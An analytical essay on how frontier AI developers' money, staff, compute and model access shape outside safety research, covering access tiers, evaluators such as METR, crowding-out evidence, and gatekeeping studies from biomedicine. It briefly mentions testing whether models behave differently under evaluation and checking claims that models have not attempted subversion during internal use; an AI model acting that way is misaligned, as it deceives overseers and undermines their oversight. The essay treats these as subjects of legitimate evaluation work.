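# Who Controls the Resources for AI Safety Research, and How Outsiders Get Access to Frontier Models

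## What developers hold and what outside researchers need

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Researchers test whether a model can help someone build a weapon or break into a network, check whether it behaves differently under test than in ordinary use, and design training and monitoring methods that catch bad behaviour early. Much of this work concerns the most capable general-purpose models, which are trained by only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Insiders are the safety researchers these frontier developers employ. Outsiders are researchers, evaluators and auditors whom the developer does not employ. They work at universities, non-profits, firms and government bodies, or alone.

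A company that wants to sell a model also judges whether the model is safe enough to sell. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) calls this a structural conflict of interest, which includes internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early. Several of the paper's nearly fifty authors work for organisations that would carry out the independent checks it recommends. Outside researchers are further from that internal pressure, but they depend on the companies for much of what their research requires. Concentrating resources in a few companies could therefore displace outside research, but it could also support it, because outsiders can study frontier models only if someone builds them.

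### Models, weights and internal deployment

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Brundage and colleagues count a model as frontier if its performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best. They define the frontier by capability rather than computing power or cost because capability is more directly related to risk.

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, alter it, or train it to stop refusing requests. Some companies publish their weights, but OpenAI and Anthropic keep those of their strongest models secret. Customers use these models through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text to the company's servers and receive the model's reply. The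 company can filter, log, limit and charge for everything that passes through the API. During training, the developer also saves copies of the weights at intervals, called checkpoints. A researcher with access to these can compare them to find out roughly when a behaviour first appeared.

A developer may use a model long before customers see it, or without ever selling it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. The internal version can differ a good deal from the public one. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for research, and they may let an internal system read proprietary code, launch training runs or direct other AI systems. Someone who tests only the public product learns little about such a system.

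Outsiders learn almost nothing about internal models beyond what the company chooses to disclose, because these models don't generate the user complaints, press coverage and academic papers that released models do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing internal deployment, describes internally deployed systems as the ones AI researchers understand least, and acknowledges a large gap in its own information about how companies deploy them.

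### The resources at issue

Frontier developers hold large amounts of five things that safety research needs:

- Money, because much of the output (a test that finds no danger, a method that any competitor may copy) earns no revenue to pay for the work.
- Skilled people, because a tester who does not know how to get the best performance out of a model can miss an ability that it has.
- Computing power, because running a large model many thousands of times, or retraining it to see what changes, takes specialised chips in quantity.
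- Data and records, because training data, logs and internal test results help to explain where a behaviour came from and which failures the company already knows about.
- Access to models, because a finding about an older or weaker model may not hold for the strongest one.

Money can buy some of the other resources, such as computing power and skilled staff, but an unreleased model may not be for sale. A model that is for sale may cost too much to run at the scale insiders routinely use. The forum essay *Model access for third-parties* lists this among the possible causes of a "model access gap", the difference between what insiders and outsiders can use at the same time. A shortage of skilled people inside the companies can also limit access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that secure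 access takes staff time to set up, and that a developer may have few employees who know how to do it.

### Who the outsiders are

Academics choose their own questions and publish the answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) observes that most past academic work on evaluating AI systems used models whose weights, data and methods were open. Developers disrupted this established way of working when they closed the strongest models. Independent researchers have no institution to sign a confidentiality agreement or pay for computing, and they often test products that any customer can buy.

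Non-profit evaluators such as METR and SecureBio specialise in testing developers' models or reviewing their safety claims. METR measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and SecureBio works on biological risks. Commercial firms sell similar services. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consulting company Accenture alongside METR and SecureBio. Strictly speaking, an auditor has a narrower role than an evaluator, which is to check a company against a stated standard. Standards for frontier AI are still new, and Brundage and colleagues judged that, as of December 2025, frontier AI auditing in the full sense they define did not yet exist.

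Two government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. One argument for government testers is that a state can put pressure on a developer in ways that a charity cannot. Brundage and colleagues would nonetheless leave most auditing to private bodies under public supervision. They doubt that governments can hire and keep enough specialists to match the pace of the industry, and they do not want a single institution to hold all the power of oversight.

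Who counts as an outsider is a matter of choice. *Model access for third-parties* includes grantmakers, forecasters and builders of cyber-defences, but leaves out the staff of trailing developers, partly because they presumably have their own models.

### What the access is for

Outsiders want access for three purposes, each with different requirements. The first is to study the model itself. The second is to speed up their own research by using the model to write code, run experiments or review arguments. The third is to check what a company claims about its models and its conduct.

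*Model access for third-parties* is mostly about using models as research tools. Its author fears that insiders with better models will do research many times faster than anyone else. An ordinary text interface is enough for using models this way, if it provides the best model at high volume and without needless refusals. One commenter replied that studying models matters about as much and requires other kinds of access, such as the ability to retrain a model and inspect its internal numerical values. Access that is adequate for one purpose may be inadequate for the other. When a second commenter noted that OpenAI had given METR access without guardrails to its model GPT-5.6 Sol for a pre-release evaluation, someone replied that METR might be allowed only to study the model, not to use it for its own work.

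Checking a claim may require no contact with the model. Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, and give the example of the amount of computing used in training, which can't be established by questioning the model. METR (2026) did this kind of work when it reviewed the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It published a first review, then an updated one that anticipated changes to the report. At OpenAI, the evaluator Apollo Research is to assess the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The evidence for or against that claim is in the company's logs.

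### Four kinds of access

Casper and colleagues took the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing and added a fourth, outside-the-box.

Black-box access lets a researcher send inputs to a model and read its outputs, but nothing more. An evaluator might ask a model several hundred questions about handling dangerous pathogens and count the useful answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any auditor needs at least this much access, because it yields concrete evidence about the system itself rather than about a description of it. But testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so the result depends on which ones they think of, and they can easily miss a failure that only a rare phrase triggers.

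Grey-box access gives a researcher a partial view of the model's workings, such as output probabilities, reasoning text or some internal values. Suppose a model would answer "yes" to a certain question one time in ten thousand. A tester would have to ask the question tens of thousands of times to estimate that rate from the answers alone, but could read it from the output probabilities after a single query.

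White-box access is the full ability to inspect a model's weights and internal values and to modify the model. For example, a tester attacking the model can use its internals to calculate which change to a prompt would most raise the chance of a forbidden answer, instead of guessing.

Outside-the-box access gives evaluators information about the model through training data, code, documents, records and conversations with staff. An evaluator who learns that the test questions were in the training data, for example, knows that a high score may reflect memory rather than ability. The information can range from full internal test reports to a bare assurance. Charnock and colleagues mention one such assurance, in which OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

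A label such as "black-box access" is not enough to establish what an evaluator had access to, partly because researchers define the labels differently. Casper and colleagues say grey-box access does not allow fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on new examples). Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box, and as white-box only if the evaluator also rewrites the mathematical objective. Charnock and colleagues also class access to a model's reasoning text as black-box, while Brundage and colleagues class it as grey-box. The labels also don't specify which version of a model was tested. A tester who only reads outputs has black-box access whether the system is the public product or an unreleased helpful-only version with its filters off, but will usually learn far more about what the model can do from the unfiltered version.

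Developers have reasons to limit what they share. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says that stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. Anthropic says that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Brundage and colleagues, who want much deeper access for auditors, accept that many of these details should stay confidential.

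### Crowding out, crowding in and the counterfactual

In economics, crowding out occurs when one party's spending displaces another's. The textbook example is government borrowing that raises interest rates and so discourages private investment. In safety research, crowding out is a fall in outside research caused by insiders' spending or control, and crowding in is a rise with the same cause.

Crowding out and crowding in are both claims about what outsiders would have done if developers had spent or controlled less. A trend over time cannot establish either, because the same trend is compatible with both. In an invented example, outsiders publish 100 safety studies one year and 150 the next, while developers double their safety budgets. If outsiders would have published 200 studies in the second year had those budgets stayed flat, the developers crowded out 50, even though outside research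 grew by half. If outsiders would have published 120, the developers crowded in 30.

The right counterfactual also differs for spending and control. For spending, the comparison is with a world in which developers hired fewer safety researchers or gave fewer grants, and the effect depends on what those people would have done instead. Some might have stayed at universities and studied the same problems, while others might have left the field. For control, the useful comparison is with a world in which the company built the same model but shared it more widely. A world without the model is a poor comparison because there would have been nothing to share.

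A gap in access therefore does not by itself prove crowding out, because we would also need to know how much research would have taken place without that obstacle. Crowding out also does not prove that safety research as a whole has shrunk. When a scientist moves from a university to a developer and continues the same project, outside research loses one scientist, but the total amount of research may stay the same, or even rise if the company supplies better tools. The move does reduce the number of people who can publish an unwelcome result without asking their employer. The most persuasive evidence comes from cases where insiders' money or control changed for reasons unrelated to outsiders' plans. Researchers can then compare outside work before and after the change, or with and without it, to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

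### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Before 2026, outsiders could usually buy access to a model close to the best. *Model access for third-parties* reports that by late June 2026 the strongest internal models were not for sale to the public. Researchers who commented on the essay complained that safeguards on released models blocked some of their work. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. Both had signed agreements by late November, but researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that OpenAI's terms fell well short of its promise.

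## How developers' spending can displace or support outside research

A developer that hires safety researchers and rents data centres competes with universities and non-profits for people and chips. It may also help them by publishing a method they could not have afforded to invent, or by paying for a fellowship. An outside group can feel both effects at once, so its experience is a poor guide to the net effect.

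### Salaries and computing

Developers' spending displaces outside research most directly through pay. Fortune (2025) reported that demand for leading AI researchers had far outrun supply. When companies bid for scarce qualified people, salaries rise, and an outside employer with a fixed budget can afford fewer staff. Much of the bidding is between developers, as when the safety researcher Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic. Even when nobody leaves a university or other outside employer, those employers have to match the salaries developers offer.

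METR has felt this pressure. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, wrote in an undated forum post under the name elizabethbarnes that METR needs staff who might otherwise work for a developer, because developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on the details of how they train their models. She added that "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies meant fundraising put some limit on hiring. METR now advertises base salaries competitive with those of the top developers. In 2026 its job postings offered up to $503,000, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

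The amount of computing an outsider needs matters as much as its price. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a collection of databases updated in November 2026, estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year. Demand on that scale may raise the price of chips for everyone, but newer chips also make each calculation cheaper, and it is unclear which effect has been larger for outsiders.

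The amount of computing needed to keep up has grown. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) reports that the computing used to train machine-learning models had doubled every six months on average since the early 2010s. It also points out that company labs often get computing free or at a discount from a parent or partner that owns data centres, and that they employ engineers to keep large clusters running, advantages that universities rarely have.

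### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose outside organisations together have a yearly budget B, and each researcher costs a salary w plus computing k. The number of researchers they can employ is then

N = B / (w + k)

A $60 million budget for outside research supports 200 researchers if each costs $200,000 in salary and $100,000 in other costs. If developers' demand raises salaries to $300,000 and other costs to $200,000, the same budget supports only 120, and keeping all 200 would take $100 million.

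Company support can enter the formula in two places. A cash grant raises B, while free computing lowers k.

| Situation after prices rise | B | w | k | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No company support | $60M | $300,000 | $200,000 | 120 |
| Companies grant $40M | $100M | $300,000 | $200,000 | 200 |
| Companies grant $40M, other funders withdraw $20M | $80M | $300,000 | $200,000 | 160 |
| Companies supply all computing free | $60M | $300,000 | $0 | 200 |

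A $40 million grant brings the number of researchers back to 200, but they may not all be free to choose their topics. If the companies attach conditions to their grants, they decide what 80 of the researchers study, and only the other 120 choose for themselves, the same number as with no grant. If the companies provide free computing, all 200 nominally choose their own topics, but they depend on companies that could withdraw it.

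The formula leaves out the supply of people. If only 120 qualified researchers would take an outside job at $300,000, another $40 million would mostly go to higher pay or more computing for those 120, rather than to hiring 80 more. METR may be in a similar position. According to Business Standard, Barnes told Business Insider in 2026 that METR had raised substantial funding and that its problem was finding talent.

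### Other funders and the choice of topics

A foundation that wants its money to make the most difference has a reason to avoid funding work that someone else will pay for. If it sees developers building large safety teams, it may move its grants to another cause, and outside research would shrink without any company intending it.

Donors do reason this way. Under Barnes's post, one commenter tentatively advised individual donors in the effective altruism movement (people who try to give where money does the most good) to look elsewhere, because METR had shown that it could raise money from other sources. The commenter was referring to an award from The Audacious Project, a philanthropic fund. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) put METR's part of the award at about $17 million. The commenter was therefore worried about duplicating another philanthropy's money, so this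 is not a case of a developer displacing a donor.

Company money can also change what outsiders study. LMArena (2026), a firm that rates models using feedback from millions of users, sells evaluations to developers and other businesses. Its annualised revenue from this service passed $30 million within four months of launch. The evaluations measure how useful models are in fields such as software, law and medicine, and developers can use the results to improve their products. Developers have less commercial reason to pay for tests that look for dangers, because the findings might delay a release.

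Developers' spending may lead researchers to change topic even if they take no company money. Nur Ahmed, who studies industry's role in AI research, told the Financial Times that many researchers he had spoken to had abandoned lines of research because they lacked the computing or engineers to compete with industry (quoted in Slashdot's *Risk of 'Industrial Capture' Looms Over AI Revolution*). Most of them presumably went on to study something else, in which case outside research lost their work on the original topics, though not the researchers themselves.

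### What outsiders gain

Published models let outsiders do research they could not have started on their own. Google released the language model BERT in 2018, and few academic labs could have trained a comparable one. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of papers studying BERT and its close relatives at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or about 3% of the total. It is unclear from this count what those researchers would have worked on otherwise, and Besiroglu and colleagues note that a company may release a model partly to get outsiders to work on its own techniques.

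Companies have other reasons to publish, such as cheaper testing and easier recruitment, but they can decide that secrecy matters more. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found some evidence that the number of public AI papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They cite reporting that the company may be withholding research for competitive reasons.

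Trained people also leave developers for outside research. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she started what became METR. Strauss and colleagues say that academics constantly move to company labs and back, so counting only departures from universities overstates the net loss.

Developers run fellowship and credit programmes for outsiders, and even a group that refuses their money may accept free computing. METR, for example, takes no funding from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" (free use of the companies' models) for evaluations, research and engineering. In the worked example, such free use lowers k but does not change B.

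Donations by founders and staff could become the largest of these flows. Anthropic listed its shares in late 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that the seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their holdings, a pledge worth $112 billion at the listing price, and that the company matches employees' gifts of shares. It is unknown how much will go to AI safety, but one thousandth of the founders' pledge would be $112 million. The charities KSL describes mostly work on poverty and animal welfare, and many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

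METR would not receive any of this directly. Barnes wrote in the post that METR was open, within limits, to donations from individual employees of developers, but METR now refuses gifts made by employees of frontier companies or at their direction.

Investors' gains are harder to trace. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, co-founded Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass alleged that Moskovitz's Anthropic stake helps fund METR through Coefficient Giving. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the allegation without verifying it, and quoted Moskovitz as saying that his foundation holds all the shares and that he doesn't personally benefit from them. METR's published list of supporters doesn't include Coefficient Giving, but the list is incomplete.

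### Outsiders' share of AI research

People who complain about displacement tend to merge three claims: outsiders' share of research has fallen, outsiders do less research than before, and company spending is the cause. Outsiders' share can fall even while they do more research, if companies' research grows faster.

The evidence for a falling share is strong, but most of it is several years old and covers AI research in general. The best-known figures come from a 2023 *Science* article by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, which their institute, MIT IDE, summarised in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*. The share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who went to industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. The number of AI faculty whom companies hired away rose eightfold from 2006. Industry's share of the ten largest AI models rose from 11% in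 2010 to 96% in 2021. In image recognition, company models in 2021 had on average 29 times as many parameters as academic ones, a measure the article uses as a rough stand-in for computing power.

Besiroglu and colleagues measured the computing gap differently. Among 650 notable models, they called a model large-scale if it used more computing than three quarters of the models from the same period. Academic labs produced about 65% of the large-scale models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. The researchers also compared the hardware described in 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021. Teams with industry authors reported hardware five times as powerful as that of other teams, and about 30% of industry teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academics.

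Other measures are consistent with this. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) counts 25 state-of-the-art models from industry teams in 2022 and two from academic teams. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), a newer review, still puts the share of new PhDs entering industry at 70% and repeats a finding that industry produced all ten of the largest models in 2023.

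The number of new AI PhDs entering academia can rise even as the share who do so falls. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) reports that 42.1% of new AI PhDs in North America took academic jobs in 2010, compared with 23.7% in 2019. Over the same period, AI grew from 14.2% to about 23% of all US computer science PhDs. Multiplying these shares suggests that AI graduates who took academic jobs went from about 6.0% of all new computer science PhDs to about 5.5%, though this is approximate because the regions differ slightly. If the total number of new computer science PhDs per year grew by more than about a tenth over those nine years, more new AI PhDs took academic jobs in 2019 than in 2010.

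The same caution applies to large models. Besiroglu and colleagues define "large-scale" relative to other models of the time, so academics can train bigger models every year and still reach a point where none count as large-scale. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* finds that academic models grew significantly too.

### Who publishes on which safety topics

Strauss and colleagues studied safety research specifically, starting with 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) that five companies and six leading US universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They used a language model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, which they sorted into eight topics. For most comparisons, they divided credit for each paper among institutions in proportion to the number of authors from each.

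Universities wrote most of the safety papers (795 to the companies' 383 before that adjustment), but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety work than any of the six universities. Company papers were mostly about alignment (training models to behave as intended) and testing. Academics did nearly all the influential work on ethics and bias.

Strauss and colleagues argue that companies neglect harms that appear once products are in use. They searched titles and abstracts for words linked to high-risk subjects, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, and found them in 4% of company papers and 6% of academic ones. The gap is small and varies a good deal by subject. There were 53 academic papers on misinformation and 8 from companies, so academics gave the subject nearly three times as large a share of their output. Hallucinations and coding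 errors, which make a product worse and may expose its maker to lawsuits, were the subject of 28 academic papers and 24 company papers, about twice as large a share of the companies' output. Companies seem to favor problems that customers notice rather than to neglect deployed products in general.

The study has gaps that limit what it can show about displacement. It covers only six universities, leaves out non-profit evaluators such as METR, and uses a keyword search that misses papers with different wording. It also counts only the research that companies publish. Most importantly, academics and companies may study different topics for several reasons. Academics may study bias because companies have left it to them, because they think it matters more, or because they can do so without access to a developer's records. Only the last reason would suggest that developers' control limits what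 outsiders can do.

### Whether outside safety work has shrunk

Available counts suggest that the field has grown. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that technical AI safety had about 600 full-time-equivalent workers in 2025, up from 300 in 2022. Its estimate for non-technical work rose from 100 to 500. These totals include company teams as well as outsiders. The author estimated some teams' sizes from their published research and acknowledged that the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind might be too low. Readers also named organisations that the count had missed.

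Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column, made a rough count of the people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column, gives her total as roughly 373 out of more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%, with about 200 of the 373 at OpenAI. Subtracting 373 from 600 would not give a meaningful count of outsiders, because the two figures are from different years and may define safety work differently.

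Funding for at least one prominent outsider has risen sharply. METR announced on 14 August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It received $13.6 million in total contributions in 2024, according to a tax filing cited by CNBC. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR said it could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026 for each of its three main lines of work, and the new commitments are several times that total. This is evidence against the idea that developers' safety spending simply drives other funders away, because METR studies the same models and risks as the developers' own teams and so should have been among the first to lose funding.

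The two METR totals aren't directly comparable, since commitments may be paid over several years. The $71 million works out to about $24 million a year if spread over three years, well above the 2024 figure of $13.6 million, but only about $14 million a year, roughly the 2024 level, if spread over five. Higher costs would also reduce how much research the money buys. If METR's cost per researcher had risen from $300,000 to $500,000, as in the worked example, $13.6 million would have paid for about 45 researchers and $24 million would pay for about 48. METR can raise more in the meantime, but funding can grow much more than the amount of research it pays for.

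Commercial evaluators have grown as well. Vals AI, which builds tests of how models perform in particular industries, went from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, CNBC reports. Two organisations are too few to represent the whole field, and an evaluator's success is little evidence of how a university lab that lost its students to industry is doing. But I know of no count that shows outside safety research as a whole getting smaller.

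### Whether company spending is the cause

Neil Thompson told MIT Sloan that one might worry about academics being priced out of AI, and that his research with Ahmed and Wahed shows this "in fact happening". Their figures fit that explanation, but also others. A PhD graduate may join a company for the salary, which is a matter of price in the ordinary sense, or for reasons that are not, such as the computing or the most interesting problems being there.

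Besiroglu and colleagues came closer to testing the role of computing. Across 25 sub-fields of machine learning, with about 1.2 million publications from 2012 to 2021, they compared how often abstracts used words such as "GPU" with the share of papers written by academics alone. A 10% rise in the use of such words was associated with a 1.73% fall in the academic-only share overall and a 2.76% fall in language modelling. This is only a correlation, and the academic-only share is an imperfect measure of how much research academics do. A team that adds a single company co-author no longer counts as academic-only, even if it does more research than before, perhaps with the company's computers.

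An earlier study, *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020), made a more serious attempt to establish causation by treating the largely unexpected takeoff of deep learning in 2012 as a natural experiment. It analysed 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. After 2012, large technology firms increased their presence at the major AI conferences, but so did universities ranked in the world's top 50. Less prestigious universities fell behind, which Ahmed and Wahed attribute to differences in access to computing. Being outside industry was therefore not enough to make a university lose ground. The change in 2012 was also in how much computing good research required, not in how much companies spent on safety.

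The data indicate that outsiders' share of AI research has fallen, at least for large models, computing and new PhDs. Outside safety research appears to have grown in absolute terms, but it is unclear whether it would have grown faster without the developers' spending. Barnes's account of competing for staff is good evidence that high salaries can hold an outside group back, but we can't tell from it how many researchers the field has lost, or how many entered it because the companies made the subject important. Economists have estimated such effects in other sciences using funding changes unrelated to researchers' plans.

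AI safety may soon provide such a change. Anthropic's employees will become free to give away their shares in spring 2027, and the timing depends on the rules of the share sale, not on what outside researchers need. Researchers could then compare groups that accept such gifts with groups that, like METR, refuse them. The comparison will be imperfect because funders have already begun to adjust. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to the charity evaluator GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more money to arrive.

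## Gatekeepers and peer review: evidence from other sciences

Insiders can hold back outside research through control as well as spending. In most sciences, the gatekeepers with the most control are established researchers, who sit on grant panels and advise journals on which papers to accept. Their effect is hard to measure because a project that an outsider never starts leaves no record. But gatekeepers sometimes die or leave for reasons unrelated to the state of their field, and economists can then observe who enters the field.

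### When a leading scientist dies

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines what happened to small areas of biomedical research after a leading researcher in them died. The title refers to the physicist Max Planck's remark that new scientific truths are accepted because their opponents eventually die.

They started with 12,935 elite life scientists, whom they call stars. A scientist could qualify through large grants, high citation counts, patents, early prizes or membership of a national academy. Of these stars, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still publishing or holding grants. Their median age at death was 61, and 185 died suddenly.

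The economists next defined the areas each star had worked in. In the life sciences, the head of a laboratory is normally the last author on its papers. For each paper on which a star was last author in the five years before death, the economists used a tool from PubMed, the US index of biomedical literature, to collect the articles closest to it in subject. The tool compares keywords, titles and abstracts, not citations or collaborations. Each resulting set counts as one subfield. Ira Herskowitz, a biologist who died in 2003, was last author on 12 papers in his final five years, so he has 12 subfields. One consists of his 1998 *Science* paper on how yeast forms spores, plus 72 related articles. The 452 stars yielded 3,076 subfields, most with little or no overlap.

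A subfield may grow or shrink after a death for other reasons, so the economists needed a comparison. They looked in the same journal and year for papers whose last author was a star who was still alive, of about the same age, with a similar number of co-authors and citations. One match for the yeast paper was a study of hepatitis C by Alan Perelson, also in *Science* in 1998. The matching produced 31,142 control subfields, each with an imaginary date of death copied from its match. At that date, subfields in the two groups averaged about 76 and 77 articles, and their output had followed similar paths until then.

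The effect of a death is the change in the subfields that lost a star minus the change in the controls over the same years. The statistical model also adjusts for the calendar year and the age of the subfield. It produces a coefficient β, which translates into a percentage change of

100 × (e^β − 1)

so that a coefficient of 0.082, for instance, means a rise of about 8.6%.

Finally, they split the articles by author. An article counts as a collaborator's if any of its identified authors had published with the star before the death. All others count as non-collaborators' work. They leave out the star's own papers, since those would stop in any case.

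After a death, collaborators published 20.7% less in the subfield and non-collaborators published 8.6% more. Because collaborators had written only about 11% of the articles, the increase outweighed the decline. Total output rose by about 5%, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Both effects grew over the following years. Grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of this research, also fell for collaborators and rose for non-collaborators.

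The extra papers were unusually influential. Azoulay and colleagues ranked each article by long-run citations among all biomedical articles from the same year, and estimated the effect separately for each rank. The percentages below are converted from their coefficients.

| Citation rank of the article | Change in non-collaborators' output |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −2.8% (not statistically significant) |
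| Second quarter | +0.8% (not statistically significant) |
| Third quarter | +3.1% (not statistically significant) |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13.3% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26.1% |
| Top 1% | +37.7% |

Most of the growth came from established researchers in other areas who had published little or nothing in the subfield while the star was alive. The star's old competitors accounted for little of the change. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central topics but drew on different literature. The number of articles that cited nothing from within the subfield rose by about 14%, while the number that cited at least some of it did not rise. The newcomers also cited newer work. Few of their papers seem to have overturned what the field believed, judging by a separate measure of how far a paper displaces its predecessors.

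The newcomers wrote more in the dead star's subfield but correspondingly less elsewhere, so their total output did not rise. There is no sign that the stars had kept outsiders out of science altogether, only out of particular subjects. Whether the move was a gain depends on the value of the work the newcomers gave up, which nobody can observe. In an earlier working paper under the same title, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin concluded that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long". In the published article they call the implications for social welfare ambiguous and decline to draw policy conclusions.

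### Why outsiders had stayed away

There is little evidence that the stars used power over grants and journals to keep rivals out. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars sat on an NIH study section, the kind of panel that scores grant applications, and only three edited a journal. Leaving those few out of the analysis hardly changed the results.

Azoulay and colleagues then looked for other barriers by splitting the subfields in half on various measures and comparing how much non-collaborators' output rose in each half. The last five rows of the table cover only subfields whose star was in the more highly cited half, because most of the entry happened there. The percentages are again converted from published coefficients.

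| Measure | Rise in the lower half | Rise in the upper half |
|---|---|---|
| Star's citations | 3.7% | 13.3% |
| Star's NIH funding | 1.4% | 17.6% |
| Closeness of the subfield's topics | 22.4% | 6.9% |
| Closeness of its co-author network | 13.8% | 6.6% |
| Editorials written by the star's collaborators | 15.8% | 9.0% |
| Collaborators on NIH grant panels | 14.3% | −7.5% |
| Collaborators' share of the subfield's NIH funding | 19.0% | 8.8% |

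The first two rows concern the star's eminence. Newcomers arrived mainly where the dead scientist had been especially accomplished. The economists conclude that the prospect of challenging such a field's leading figure often deters outsiders from entering it. This can happen without anyone rejecting a paper or blocking a grant.

The next two rows concern how tightly knit the subfield was. Subfields attracted fewer newcomers after the death if everyone in them worked on nearly the same questions or if the same people kept writing papers together. A third measure, based on how often a subfield's papers cite each other, gave the same ordering. The differences between the halves were not statistically significant.

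The remaining rows concern the star's surviving collaborators. Journal editors tend to write editorials, so the number of editorials by these collaborators is a rough measure of their influence over publication. Newcomers were scarcer where collaborators had more influence over publication, sat on more grant panels or held more of the funding. The estimate for grant panels, a fall of 7.5%, is striking but well within the margin of error. Only 1,552 subfields had a star with an above-median number of collaborators on panels, compared with 15,338 in the other group.

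The data therefore provide the strongest evidence against direct control by the star and the most support for deterrence by eminence. Control by allies and closeness of the field have weaker support, though the estimates consistently point in the same direction. All of these comparisons are correlational because, although the deaths were close to random, it was not random which subfields were tightly knit or had many powerful allies.

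More data of this kind also wouldn't settle whether stars deterred newcomers, because nobody asked the newcomers why they had stayed away. A star with a lot of NIH funding is eminent but also takes up money that others could have had, so the large difference in the row for the star's NIH funding may partly reflect resources. After a star died, collaborators' grants fell while other people's rose, and the prospect of that money could have attracted newcomers who had never been intimidated.

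### What expert reviewers add

If allies on panels discourage newcomers, one remedy would be to keep reviewers away from applications close to their own work. But Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that NIH reviewers are both better informed about projects in their own area and biased in favour of them, so this remedy would lose some expertise while reducing bias.

These two tendencies are hard to tell apart, because a panel that funds many applicants from its members' own area may be showing favouritism or may know that the applicants are good. Li's method, set out in a draft, Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, starts from a simple model. A committee wants to fund a project only if its expected quality exceeds U, the value of the best alternative use of the money. It relies on a reviewer who receives an extra private benefit B when a project in his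 own area wins. An impartial reviewer recommends a project when

expected quality > U

and a biased one recommends it when

expected quality > U − B

Suppose, for illustration, that U is 50 and B is 10. The biased reviewer recommends everything he thinks is worth more than 40. The committee knows this but still does best to follow him as long as the projects he recommends are worth more than 50 on average. If B is large enough, their average value falls to 50 or below, and the committee learns nothing useful from his advice.

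The model also suggests a way to separate bias from expertise. Bias raises the chances of every applicant in the reviewer's area, while expertise raises the chances of the good ones and lowers those of the bad ones, because the reviewer can tell them apart.

To test this, Li linked almost 100,000 grant applications to the committees that judged them. She treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Better scientists attract more citations, so simply comparing applicants with more and fewer close reviewers would confuse closeness with quality. To separate the two, she used the fact that committees have both permanent members, who serve four-year terms, and temporary members, whom the NIH calls in as needed. The two groups have similar scientific records, but permanent members have more influence. She therefore compared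 applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same total number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members.

She also needed to know how good the rejected applications were. Researchers often apply with work that is nearly finished and publish it even if they get no grant. So she matched application titles to papers the same applicants published too soon afterwards for the grant to have funded them, and counted the papers' citations.

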